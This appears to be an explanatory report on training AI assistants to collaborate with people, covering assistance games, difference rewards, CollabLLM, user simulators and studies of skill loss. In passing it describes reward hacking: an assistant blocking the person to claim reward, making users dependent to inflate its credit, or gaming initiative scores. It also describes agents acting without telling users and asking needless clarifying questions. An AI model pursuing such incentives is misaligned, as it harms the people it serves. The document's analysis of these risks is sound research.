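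$$J = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right]$$

At time $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the environment, $a_t^H$ is the person's action and $a_t^R$ is the assistant's. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count a little less. The assistant chooses its action based on what both have done so far, without seeing $\theta$.

This gives the assistant a reason to find out what the person wants, by watching or asking, because a wrong guess hurts both of them. It also removes one reason to deceive. If the person wrongly believes that the work went well, the reward stays low, since it depends on whether the work met the goal rather than on the person's opinion.

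Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one set in a version of Minecraft, where the person can see a blueprint of a house but the assistant can't. They build on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

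Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the standard method described earlier, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, its guesses about the house are mostly wrong, so it mainly learns that touching blocks loses points. The shared reward also changes with the other player's actions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the assistant's own. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

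AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves:

1. A neural network reads the history of both players' actions. For each position in the grid, it estimates the probability of each type of block belonging there. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant, and estimates the reward still to come.
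2. A search procedure tries out one of the suggested actions in simulation. It draws a likely human action from the network's predictions, works out the new state of the building, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals.
3. The search repeats this many times and looks several moves ahead, with more attention to actions that have done well so far. The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.
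4. After a batch of games, training corrects the network's predictions using the real goal, the other player's real actions and the reward they earned. It also moves the network's suggestions towards the choices that the search made.

Suppose the network assigns an 80% probability that a stone block belongs in an empty corner. Placing one there has an expected reward of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$, so the assistant should place it. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant should work elsewhere until the person's next few blocks make the plan clearer.

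Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with a model of a human builder on 1,000 houses that it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The network did just as well without the search once training was over, so AssistanceZero's advantage wasn't simply extra computing time in each game.

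The choice of human model mattered a good deal, much as in *Overcooked*. A model trained only to earn reward finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. A model trained only to imitate people, using 18 games by five players, finished 17%. Combining imitation with search raised this to 44%. Assistants that had practised with this combined kind of model did best, and those that had practised with reward-maximising models did worst.

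Sixteen people each built a house with no help, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a skilled human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had put several blocks in the wrong place and the person broke one or two, it would break the rest.

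This is the best evidence so far that a policy can learn to help with a goal it can't see. But the researchers could compute the reward only because they had chosen the goal themselves, giving each participant a blueprint that never changed. Someone with a muddled draft has no blueprint, and may find out what they want only by reading the assistant's attempts. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by having one language model play the person and another judge whether the task is complete. For code, hidden tests could replace the judge. For most other conversations, the judge would have to make the kind of assessment that is hard to verify.

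### Language models with other models as partners

Language models can already practise collaboration on checkable tasks if their partners are other models. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, trained a 27-billion-parameter policy in a team with three larger models, whose weights stayed fixed. In one set-up, the models answer a question separately, then revise their answers after reading each other's. The policy's reward is the score of the team's final answer, so it can earn full marks for a wrong answer that helps the others avoid a mistake, and nothing for a right answer that it explains too poorly to convince them.

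What a trainer really wants to reward is the policy's contribution, meaning the team's score minus the score $b$ that the partners would have got without it. Measuring $b$ would normally mean running the team again without the policy. But $b$ is the same in every rollout for a question, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so it cancels:

$$(R_j - b) - \mathrm{mean}(R - b) = R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)$$

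Here $R_j$ is the team's score in rollout $j$.

Across eight tasks and three ways of combining the models, this method gave the best team score in 21 of 24 cases. It raised average team scores by 4.0 to 5.4 points compared with the untrained policy. Training on the policy's own answers usually helped the team too, but on a set of multilingual questions, one policy trained this way improved by 6.2 points when it worked alone and lowered its team's score by 3.6 points. So training can improve a model's individual skill while reducing its value to a team, even when an answer key determines both scores.

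A policy may also get better at reasoning in ways that a weaker partner can't follow, a problem that Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved some puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. Their method trains a "senior" model that writes each solution to a mathematics problem jointly with a "junior", a fixed copy of the senior from before training. A virtual coin toss decides which of them writes each word. A program marks the final answer, and training adjusts the senior using only the words it wrote.

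The models have to switch this often because, if they changed places only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep control by never ending one. But it can't easily avoid starting new words.

To test the result, Jiao and colleagues had the senior and the junior take turns writing whole steps of a solution, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. An ordinary GRPO model solved 55.6% of problems alone and 52.4% with the junior, keeping 94.3% of its score. The tandem-trained senior solved 54.9% alone and 54.7% with the junior, keeping 99.8%. The joint scores differ by only 2.3 points, about the standard error of each. The junior also predicted the tandem-trained senior's next words better than the ordinary model's. A simple penalty for drifting away from the junior didn't work as well, because when it was strong enough to help with handoffs, the model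 solved only 50.2% of problems alone.

Some of this should carry over to people, such as rewarding the joint result and the warning that solo training can make a model a worse partner, but the methods themselves depend on partners who don't change. In Feng and colleagues' method, $b$ cancels only because the other models are equally good in every rollout. A person remembers earlier attempts, so $b$ would change from one rollout to the next. The junior in tandem training also began as an exact copy of the senior, which makes it about the most compatible partner possible. Predicting someone's next word also isn't the same as understanding their argument. Jiao and colleagues would like to use juniors matched to different levels of human skill, but say good enough stand-ins don't yet exist for general-purpose language models.

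In both studies, the reward also depends only on the final answer, so a good answer earns the same reward even if a person was confused or shut out throughout the work.

### A good move that the partner changes

People may also ignore good advice or misunderstand it. In *The Generative Friction Trilogy*, Nath (2026) studies this using *friction interventions*, which are remarks that slow a group down so that it reconsiders an assumption. Standard training methods treat the action a policy chooses as the action that takes effect, but in a group discussion its effect depends on how the others respond.

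Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, illustrate this with a well-known card puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the group sees D, A, 4 and 7. It has to turn over as few cards as possible to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, though choosing it is a tempting mistake. Suppose the group has chosen A and 4, and an AI adviser correctly suggests turning over the odd number but doesn't mention the 4. The group may then add the 7 and settle on A, 4 and 7, which is still wrong.

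In their notation, the chance that action $a$ takes effect in situation $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi_I(a' \mid s)\,\pi_C(a \mid s, a')$$

where $\pi_I$ is the probability that the adviser says $a'$, and $\pi_C$ is the probability that the group turns $a'$ into $a$. Say a short hint leads to the right answer 90% of the time when the group takes it as intended, which happens half the time. A longer hint works 80% of the time, and the group takes it as intended in nine cases out of ten. If misunderstood hints never help, the short one succeeds 45% of the time and the long one 72%. A method that assumes the group will take every hint as intended prefers the short one.

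Nath and colleagues trained advisers with several methods, then placed each in 50 simulated group discussions of the card puzzle, with language models playing all the group members. Groups found the right cards 48.5% of the time with the method designed for friction, and 41.8% of the time with DPO, a common method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. When the researchers told the simulated members to acknowledge the advice but not act on it, the figures were 52.6% and 42.8%.

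Surprisingly, with four of the six training methods, groups did better by this measure when they were told to ignore their adviser. Nath and colleagues suggest that the members kept rephrasing the advice as they resisted it and so came to agree anyway. The instruction may also not have made the models resist very much. On a measure that gives partial credit, all six methods did slightly or considerably worse under resistance, and the friction method lost less than one percentage point. The friction method therefore seems to produce a better adviser, but the experiment is weak evidence about how real people resist advice.

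A second task, in which the simulated groups had to work out the weights of coloured blocks, shows why agreement would be a poor reward here. Groups with the DPO adviser agreed on more statements than groups with the friction adviser (5.7 against 5.1), but on average 16.6% of their shared beliefs were false, compared with 7.1%. A group can find an agent very easy to work with when it confirms apparent agreement without checking it, but *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026), a follow-up to this line of work, warns that such an agent becomes a source of false common ground.

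### Is the interface the real bottleneck?

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (May 2026) argues instead that people and AI collaborate badly because they have to take turns. The model waits while a person types or talks, and takes in nothing new while it answers. The company compares this to settling an important disagreement by email rather than in person. It also quotes another AI developer's report that some people found a leading model too slow for hands-on work and got less out of it when they used it that way. This fits METR's observation that programmers started unrelated tasks while they waited for an agent.

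The company's own model takes in audio, video and text in slices of 200 milliseconds and can speak at the same time as the person. A slower model in the background does the harder reasoning. On FD-bench v1.5, which tests how a model handles interruptions and background speech, the company's model scored 77.8, against 46.8 for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 on its fastest setting. It began replying after 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the OpenAI model. On a test of intelligence and instruction following, it scored 43.4%, while the OpenAI model scored 48.5% in its strongest reasoning mode.

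The gap is far larger on two tests that the company designed. TimeSpeak tests whether a model can speak at set times, for instance to give breathing reminders every four seconds. CueSpeak tests whether it can speak at the right moment while the person is still talking. *Native Interaction Models* (2026) lists scores of 64.7% against 4.3% on TimeSpeak and 81.7% against 2.9% on CueSpeak. These abilities are real and useful, for example to a language tutor who corrects someone's pronunciation mid-sentence. But the company built CueSpeak so that a model can't get full marks without talking over the person, which means a system that takes turns was bound to do badly.

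The background model also complicates the comparison. Goedecke, a sceptical blogger, suggests that attaching a strong reasoning model was an easy way to get impressive benchmark results. On a test of spoken reasoning, the score rises from 75.7% to 96.5% when the background model is switched on. Some of the other results are therefore weak evidence about real-time interaction, though the background model doesn't explain the advantage in timing.

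None of these benchmarks measures whether a person gets more done. FD-bench v1.5 uses recorded speech, so the speaker can't react to anything the model does. The research on games tests Thinking Machines' diagnosis better, and its results are mixed. The Minecraft assistant could learn from a broken block because it was watching while the person worked, which supports the diagnosis. But the PPO assistant had the same interface and the same chance to watch, and it built almost nothing.

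## Can the quality of the finished work serve as the reward?

The quality of the finished work can serve as the reward if someone already knows what that work should look like. The Minecraft assistants could learn from each block because the researchers had the blueprint. Conversations can be rewarded in a similar way, by letting the person and the model finish and then scoring the program, article or answer they produce. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method around this idea. Its models ask more questions and produce somewhat better work, but some of their questions are unnecessary.

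### Why models guess instead of asking

Preference training usually scores one reply at a time. A clarifying question contains no code or finished paragraph, so it looks poor beside a reply that attempts the whole job. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A guess is right half the time and scores 0.5 on average, while a question scores 0 because it leaves the request unanswered. If the person's answer would let the model succeed 95% of the time, asking succeeds nearly twice as often as guessing, but a reward for the immediate reply still trains the policy to guess.

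Good replies also don't always produce good finished work. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model helping someone write an article can earn high marks for a good introduction and later for a good conclusion, even if the two don't fit together. It might do better to ask the writer whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's engaging tone.

CollabLLM therefore gives each reply a *multiturn-aware reward*, which is the average score of the conversations that could follow from it:

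$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = E_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the reply, $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is one way the conversation might continue, and $g$ is the person's goal. The score of a whole conversation, $R^*$, has three parts:

$$R^* \approx S(\text{final work},\, y_g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

$S$ measures task success by comparing the final work with a reference solution, $y_g$. The middle term penalizes length, because the person has to read and write the *tokens* (words or parts of words). $R_{\text{judge}}$ is an AI judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how interactive the conversation was.

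The length penalty is capped at 1. For coding and mathematics, Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0005, so a conversation reaches the cap at 2,000 tokens, and any tokens after that add no penalty. The untrained model's mathematics conversations averaged 3,400 tokens.

Real people would be far too slow to continue all these conversations, so another language model, GPT-4o-mini, acts as a *user simulator*. (Whether it behaves enough like a person is a separate question.) For each candidate reply, the simulator and the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, continue the conversation for up to two more exchanges. They do this three times, and the average of the three scores is the candidate's reward. Training then makes the policy more likely to write the candidates with higher rewards.

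### A question that scores zero

In one test conversation, the simulated person asks for a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a library for processing language. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", though the person requested none of this. The person corrects it, but the final version still drops the common words and fails.

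CollabLLM starts with questions about which of NLTK's methods to use, how to handle errors, and whether the person has installed the package. Its final program passes every test.

Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies in several ways:

- An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate program, which looks more complete.
- Immediate task success was zero for both, since the program was wrong and the questions contained no program.
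- Adding the length penalty and the interactivity score put the questions slightly ahead.
- With later exchanges included, the questions won by a wide margin, especially when the trainer looked two or three exchanges ahead.

The same pattern held over whole training runs on document writing. Rewards that covered future exchanges produced better documents in fewer words than rewards for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward included all three parts. Covering more exchanges generally helped, but each one takes extra computing time, and Wu and colleagues settled on two.

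### How much better is the work?

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, the simulated person wants a document like one of 100 articles from the website Medium. The second uses 600 programming problems, and the third uses 200 mathematics problems from the hardest level of a standard collection. The table compares the untrained model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM they use for their headline figures.

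| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the original article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity in code, out of 100 | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity in mathematics, out of 100 | 44 | 46 | 60 |

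Wu and colleagues report that task performance rose by 18.5% compared with the model told to ask questions. This figure averages relative gains, and the absolute gains are small. In mathematics, for example, CollabLLM got 33 of the 200 problems right, compared with 25 for the other model. The gains in interactivity are much larger but mean less, because the judge is instructed to give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and training had already rewarded the policy for high interactivity scores.

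The study with real people is better evidence. In it, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model.

The 17.6% appears to be the difference between the 56.9% of CollabLLM's users who rated their document "very good" and the 39.3% of the untrained model's users who did. Average ratings differed much less. Microsoft's blog post *CollabLLM* reports that CollabLLM scored 0.12 points out of ten higher than the better of the other two assistants for the document and 0.14 higher for the interaction, and saved users 129 seconds.

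The time saved is the more impressive result because it shows that training did something instructions didn't. People finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the model told to ask questions, which tended to repeat itself. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while others praised CollabLLM's questions for making them think of new things. Other participants criticized CollabLLM, including one who had to repeat information they'd already given.

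The study's instructions probably helped CollabLLM, though. Participants made notes beforehand, and the researchers asked them not to paste in all the notes at once, to answer the assistant's questions, and to keep going for at least eight exchanges. CollabLLM was trained with a simulated person who had instructions to be vague at first. A model that draws information out of people will do well when they hold it back. Plenty of real requests are vague too, but many people with a page of notes would have pasted it in.

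### Questions nobody needed

The habit of asking also carries over to questions that need no clarification. Wu and colleagues tested the version of CollabLLM trained on code on Abg-CoQA, a reading test that mixes clear questions with ambiguous ones. One story describes a child's trip to the zoo with grandparents, followed by the question "Where did they go when they left?" This could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the base model. But it answered only 72.3% of the unambiguous questions directly, compared with 90.4% for the base model, and asked for clarification on the rest.

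Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often people are unclear. If a needless question is as bad as a wrong guess, CollabLLM makes the right choice more often only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous. But a needless question may take someone ten seconds to answer, while a wrong guess may waste an hour. In that case, CollabLLM is the better choice even when far fewer questions are ambiguous. The reward doesn't account for this difference in the person's time, apart from the penalty on tokens.

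### The borrowed answer key

All three of CollabLLM's tasks come with an answer key, although the method appears to train on open-ended work. Code is checked with tests, and mathematics is checked against the known solution. Documents are compared with the original Medium article using BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words two texts share, so a document would lose points wherever it improved on the original's wording. The simulated person also has the article and uses it to decide what to ask for.

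Someone writing a personal statement has no original to compare it with. In the study with real people, Wu and colleagues had to ask participants how good the documents were. The method therefore extends verifiable rewards to conversations in which the trainer knows the answer and the policy has to find it out. A trainer can hide part of almost any solved problem, so the method allows a lot of useful practice, but it doesn't cover work in which the person is still deciding what they want.

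Even a perfect score for the result doesn't show that anyone collaborated. Suppose a person working alone would score 70 on a task, the assistant alone would score 85, and the two together score 88. The pair outscores either one alone, but an assistant that ignores the person and does the whole job still earns 85, so it can get nearly all of the reward without collaborating.

Noise can easily hide the remaining three points. If scores vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 5, the assistant that ignores the person will score higher in about one comparison in three. A policy that is still learning to collaborate may also score below 85 at first, because it interrupts at the wrong moment or misunderstands the person. Training would then push it towards working alone before it had learned to collaborate well enough to earn the extra points.

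### Rewarding the difference

The contribution that Feng and colleagues wanted to reward in their language-model teams is known as a *difference reward*. For team member $i$, it is

$$D_i = R(\text{team}) - R(\text{team without } i)$$

In the example, the assistant's difference reward is 88 − 70 = 18 if it collaborates and 85 − 70 = 15 if it ignores the person. The gap is still three points because the 70 cancels out, as the partners' score did in Feng and colleagues' method.

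The subtraction matters when the policy works with different people. If it helps an expert who would have scored 90 alone reach 91, and a beginner who would have scored 40 alone reach 70, a reward based only on the finished work would be higher for the conversation with the expert. The difference reward is 1 for the expert's conversation and 30 for the beginner's.

To reward the assistant specifically for making use of the person, a trainer can subtract the assistant's solo score instead. The reward is then 3 for collaborating and 0 for ignoring the person. However, a policy could also raise this reward by getting worse at working alone. Taking the solo score from a fixed copy of the model would prevent that.

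The second term is hard to measure because it describes something that didn't happen. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, shows how well difference rewards can work when a computer can simulate it. Eight simulated agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire that spreads partly at random. The simulator replays each step without one agent's firefighting, keeping the random events the same, and rewards that agent for the burning it prevented. The burn score, which reflects how long the land burned, was 26.6% when all the agents shared one reward and 20.9% with difference rewards.

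If replaying is impossible, a trainer could try training a model to predict the missing score, as Moghaddasi also did. The predictive models forecast the team's results well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. Agents trained on the predicted credit did no better than agents that shared one reward. The effect of a single action was small compared with the random variation in the fire, so a model could forecast the team's result accurately and still be badly wrong about which agents had helped. Conversations with people probably have the same problem, since one good question has only a small effect on whether a grant application succeeds.

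Teams of language models are easy to replay, because a computer can restore the text written so far. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) pairs a "Thinker", which reasons about a mathematics problem, with a "Solver", which reads the reasoning and answers. With a shared reward, the Thinker gets full marks whenever the Solver is right, even if the Solver ignored the reasoning. The paper's method has the Solver also answer without help, and rewards the Thinker according to how much its reasoning improved the Solver's score. In the main comparison, this raised accuracy on problems similar to those in training by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45% on a set of competition problems. In some pairings the Solver did better alone than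 with the Thinker, a difference that a shared reward does not measure.

Removing a partner also changes the job of whoever is left. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each examine one region of an image and another agent combines their findings. If one agent's findings are removed, the combining agent gets incomplete input, which it never trained on. The drop in quality then partly measures how well it handles the missing findings. The same would be true of a scientist who has used an assistant every day for a year and has to write one application without it.

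### The missing comparison is expensive with people

A trainer can easily compare the finished work with what the assistant produces alone, because they can run the assistant as often as they like. Comparing it with what the person would have done alone is harder, because the person would have to repeat the task without help after already seeing the answer. Comparing groups of similar people who worked with and without the assistant gives an average difference, but no reward for any particular conversation.

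People may also not agree to such a comparison. Some developers held back tasks from METR's second experiment. One of them avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, so the comparison was missing where the difference was largest. Some developers also said that the quality of their work depended on whether they had AI, so comparing times alone would miss part of the effect.

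METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone the same task, which was to make a model-training script run faster. Each participant had eight hours of working time and one of two randomly assigned models. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a sensible way to compare two assistants, but it takes a full working day per person, and nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

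The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for every new model, or $200 a task. This excludes the cost of having people do the tasks without AI, because the post proposes estimating those times rather than measuring them. At $200 each, 10,000 training attempts would cost $2 million, and DeepSeek's run used 5.3 million attempts. Difference rewards for people therefore seem practical for checking a finished model but not for training one, unless a simulated person replaces the real one.

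### Scoring the result and the process together

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, take another route and score the process separately. In their test environment, a person and an AI agent share a workspace and can both act at any time. They plan trips, write the related-work section of a research paper, or analyse tables of data. Two of the scores concern the result: whether the pair delivers anything within the limit on steps, and how good it is if they do. The other two are the person's satisfaction, from 1 to 5, and *initiative entropy*, which measures how evenly the partners share the initiative:

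$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_N p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of partners, and $p_i$ is partner $i$'s share of the messages that a language model labels as directing the work or establishing a shared understanding. With two partners, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and a conversation in which one partner sends all of these messages scores 0.

Delivery rate and plan quality can rank agents differently. When a language model played the person, one agent working alone delivered 99.0% of its travel plans, with an average quality of 0.577 out of 1. The basic collaborative version of the same agent delivered only 67.7%, but their average quality was 0.653. If a missing plan counts as zero, the averages are 0.57 for working alone and 0.44 for collaborating, so a reward based only on results would favour leaving the person out. A third version, which first decided whether to act, send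 a message or wait, delivered 94.1% at a quality of 0.682, for an average of 0.64. Collaboration scored higher than working alone once the agent was good at it, but a policy starting from the basic version would have scored lower until it improved.

Shao and colleagues then had 99 people work with an agent of the third type, built on GPT-4o, in 150 sessions. They also ran an agent alone on each person's original request and compared its result with the one from the collaboration. This provides the easier half of the missing comparison.

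| Task | Pair's result preferred to the agent's alone | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Initiative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 3.78 | 0.88 |
| Related work | 66% | 3.06 | 0.63 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 | 0.74 |

People may favour a plan they helped to write, so the preferences could be somewhat inflated. The process scores still add information. Every session delivered a result, but Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of them and failures to keep track of the situation in 40%. Agents worked without telling the person what they were doing, or repeated a question the person had already answered. People made up for these failures by persisting until the job was done, and a reward based on the result would credit the agent for that persistence.

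In a smaller experiment that varied little besides the process, professional travel planners and data analysts used the same agent, either taking turns with it or acting whenever they liked. For travel plans, the quality of the result was about the same (0.81 with turns and 0.84 without), but satisfaction rose from 3.55 with turns to 3.95 without, and 70% preferred the version without turns. For data analysis, satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 4.25.

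Initiative entropy would make a poor reward on its own. People were happiest with data analysis, even though initiative was less evenly shared there than in travel planning. The agent wrote and ran most of the code while they thought of new questions. A policy rewarded for an even split could achieve it by handing back decisions the person would rather not make. Shao and colleagues call their process scores auditing metrics, and auditing seems the right use for them.

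### What the person can do afterwards

Neither the result nor these process scores measure how the work affects the person's own ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the largest, participants solved three easy fraction problems unaided, then worked through eleven more. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution. The assistant disappeared without warning for the last three problems.

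People with the assistant did better while they had it. On the last three problems, after losing it, they solved 71%, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and those who had lost the assistant also skipped more questions (8% against 1%). The gap was larger in an earlier fractions experiment, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the practice problems, and the assistant could help weak participants avoid exclusion.

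How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the largest experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though their scores before the practice were similar. The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and the test came immediately after. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts a day or builds up over months.

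In a 2025 trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice and later tested them without it. Relative to students with no AI, their practice scores rose by 48% and their exam scores fell by 17%, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). A second group used a tutor designed to make students engage with the problem. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that this group's practice scores rose by 127%, with no harm on the exam. A reward based on the practice work would have picked the better of the two tools, but it would also have rated the harmful one far above no AI.

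Other evidence is more encouraging. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people lost access to AI and then answered questions about a problem they had just worked on. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less-educated among them did slightly better. But the questions tested memory of that problem more than the ability to solve a new one. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a trial with 52 developers in which AI lowered comprehension scores, except among those who used it for explanations rather than delegating the work. In January, Deming was convinced that AI without guardrails harms learning, but *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) describes finding some cause for optimism after reading more than 75 studies. The harm appears to depend heavily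 on whether the assistant does the work or helps the person do it, and a score for the finished work doesn't measure which of these happened.

Difference rewards could make this worse. In the pair that scores 88, the person would score 70 alone, so the assistant's difference reward is 18. If a year of relying on the assistant lowers the person's unaided score to 60, the reward rises to 28, although the work is no better. Keeping the baseline at the original 70 removes the incentive to make people dependent, but it still doesn't reward the assistant for teaching them. Even with a later test of the person's unaided skill, a trainer would struggle to tell which of many conversations had changed it.

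## Can a simulated user take a person's place in training?

A simulated user can do part of a person's job in training, provided it has learned from what real people type. Telling a language model to act like a user is easier and more common, but in the most careful experiment so far, training with this kind of simulated user produced an assistant that people liked no better than the untrained one.

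### Why training needs simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Each of their training runs used about 100,000 conversations, with 320 in each training step. In their later study with real people, the median participant took 78 seconds to write a message. At that pace, if people had written five messages for each training conversation, they would have spent about 10,800 hours typing, which would have cost about $160,000 at the study's rate of $15 an hour. A large developer could pay that once. But each step would need 320 people at the same time, and the next step couldn't start until the slowest had finished.

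The user also has a larger role than a mathematics problem does. The problem stays the same while the policy works on it, whereas in a conversation the policy's reply affects what the person types next, and the policy then has to respond to that. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the user is part of the *environment*:

$$o_{t+1} = (o_t,\, a_t,\, u_{t+1}), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{user}}(\cdot \mid o_t, a_t)$$

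Here $o_t$ is the conversation up to the person's latest message, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, and $u_{t+1}$ is the person's next message, drawn from the range of things they might say.

Suppose an assistant has drafted a wedding speech that is too long. A model playing the user might politely ask it to cut the second paragraph and add a personal story. A real person might type "shorter", paste the original request again, or leave. A policy trained only with simulated users like this has never had to work out what "shorter" means. The self-play agents in *Overcooked* had similar trouble with partners who didn't move like copies of themselves.

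### An experiment that changed only the user

Suh and colleagues built four simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- **Plain role-play.** The model gets written instructions to act as a human user, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. It writes every message, including the first.
- **Role-play with a real opening.** The first message comes from a real conversation, and the model writes the rest.
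- **Role-play with a personality.** The opening is again real, and the instructions may also make the user impatient, careless at typing or prone to side questions.
- **Fine-tuned.** The opening is real, and the model has had further training on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Ordinary chatbot training teaches a model to write the assistant's side. This training taught it to predict the user's side, including when the user stops.

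Each simulator also received a short summary of what a real user had wanted. The two AI judges that scored the conversation saw this summary too, but the assistant did not. Every run started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the same judges, rubric and training method (GRPO). Suh and colleagues gave all five rollouts in a group the same personality, because otherwise GRPO would have penalised a reply when its simulated user happened to be impatient.

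They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic, answered some questions about it, and wrote to two unnamed assistants whose replies appeared side by side. At each of at least five turns, they picked the better reply, explained why, and continued the conversation from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

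The assistant trained with plain role-play won 50.6% of choices against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with role-play. Someone making 50 choices would pick it over the untrained assistant about 29 times, a real but modest improvement.

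Participants often described its replies as personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long or too literary. They liked the role-play assistant's complete drafts and tidy structure but often found it stiff and full of bullet points.

The two simulators differ in both their opening and later messages. To separate the effects of the two, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a test built from 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the last reply in each, and AI judges check it against a list of about eleven requirements.

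| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with a personality | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Real opening messages account for about a third of the 13-point difference in win rate between plain role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. Personalities add little, and most of the rest seems to come from more realistic follow-up messages. WildBench is probably somewhat biased toward the fine-tuned simulator, because its conversations come from the same pool of ChatGPT users as the simulator's training data. The study with real people doesn't have this problem.

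### Large gains in fiction, none in mathematics

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play depended heavily on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, 11.8 more in role-playing and 10.2 more in editing. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding.

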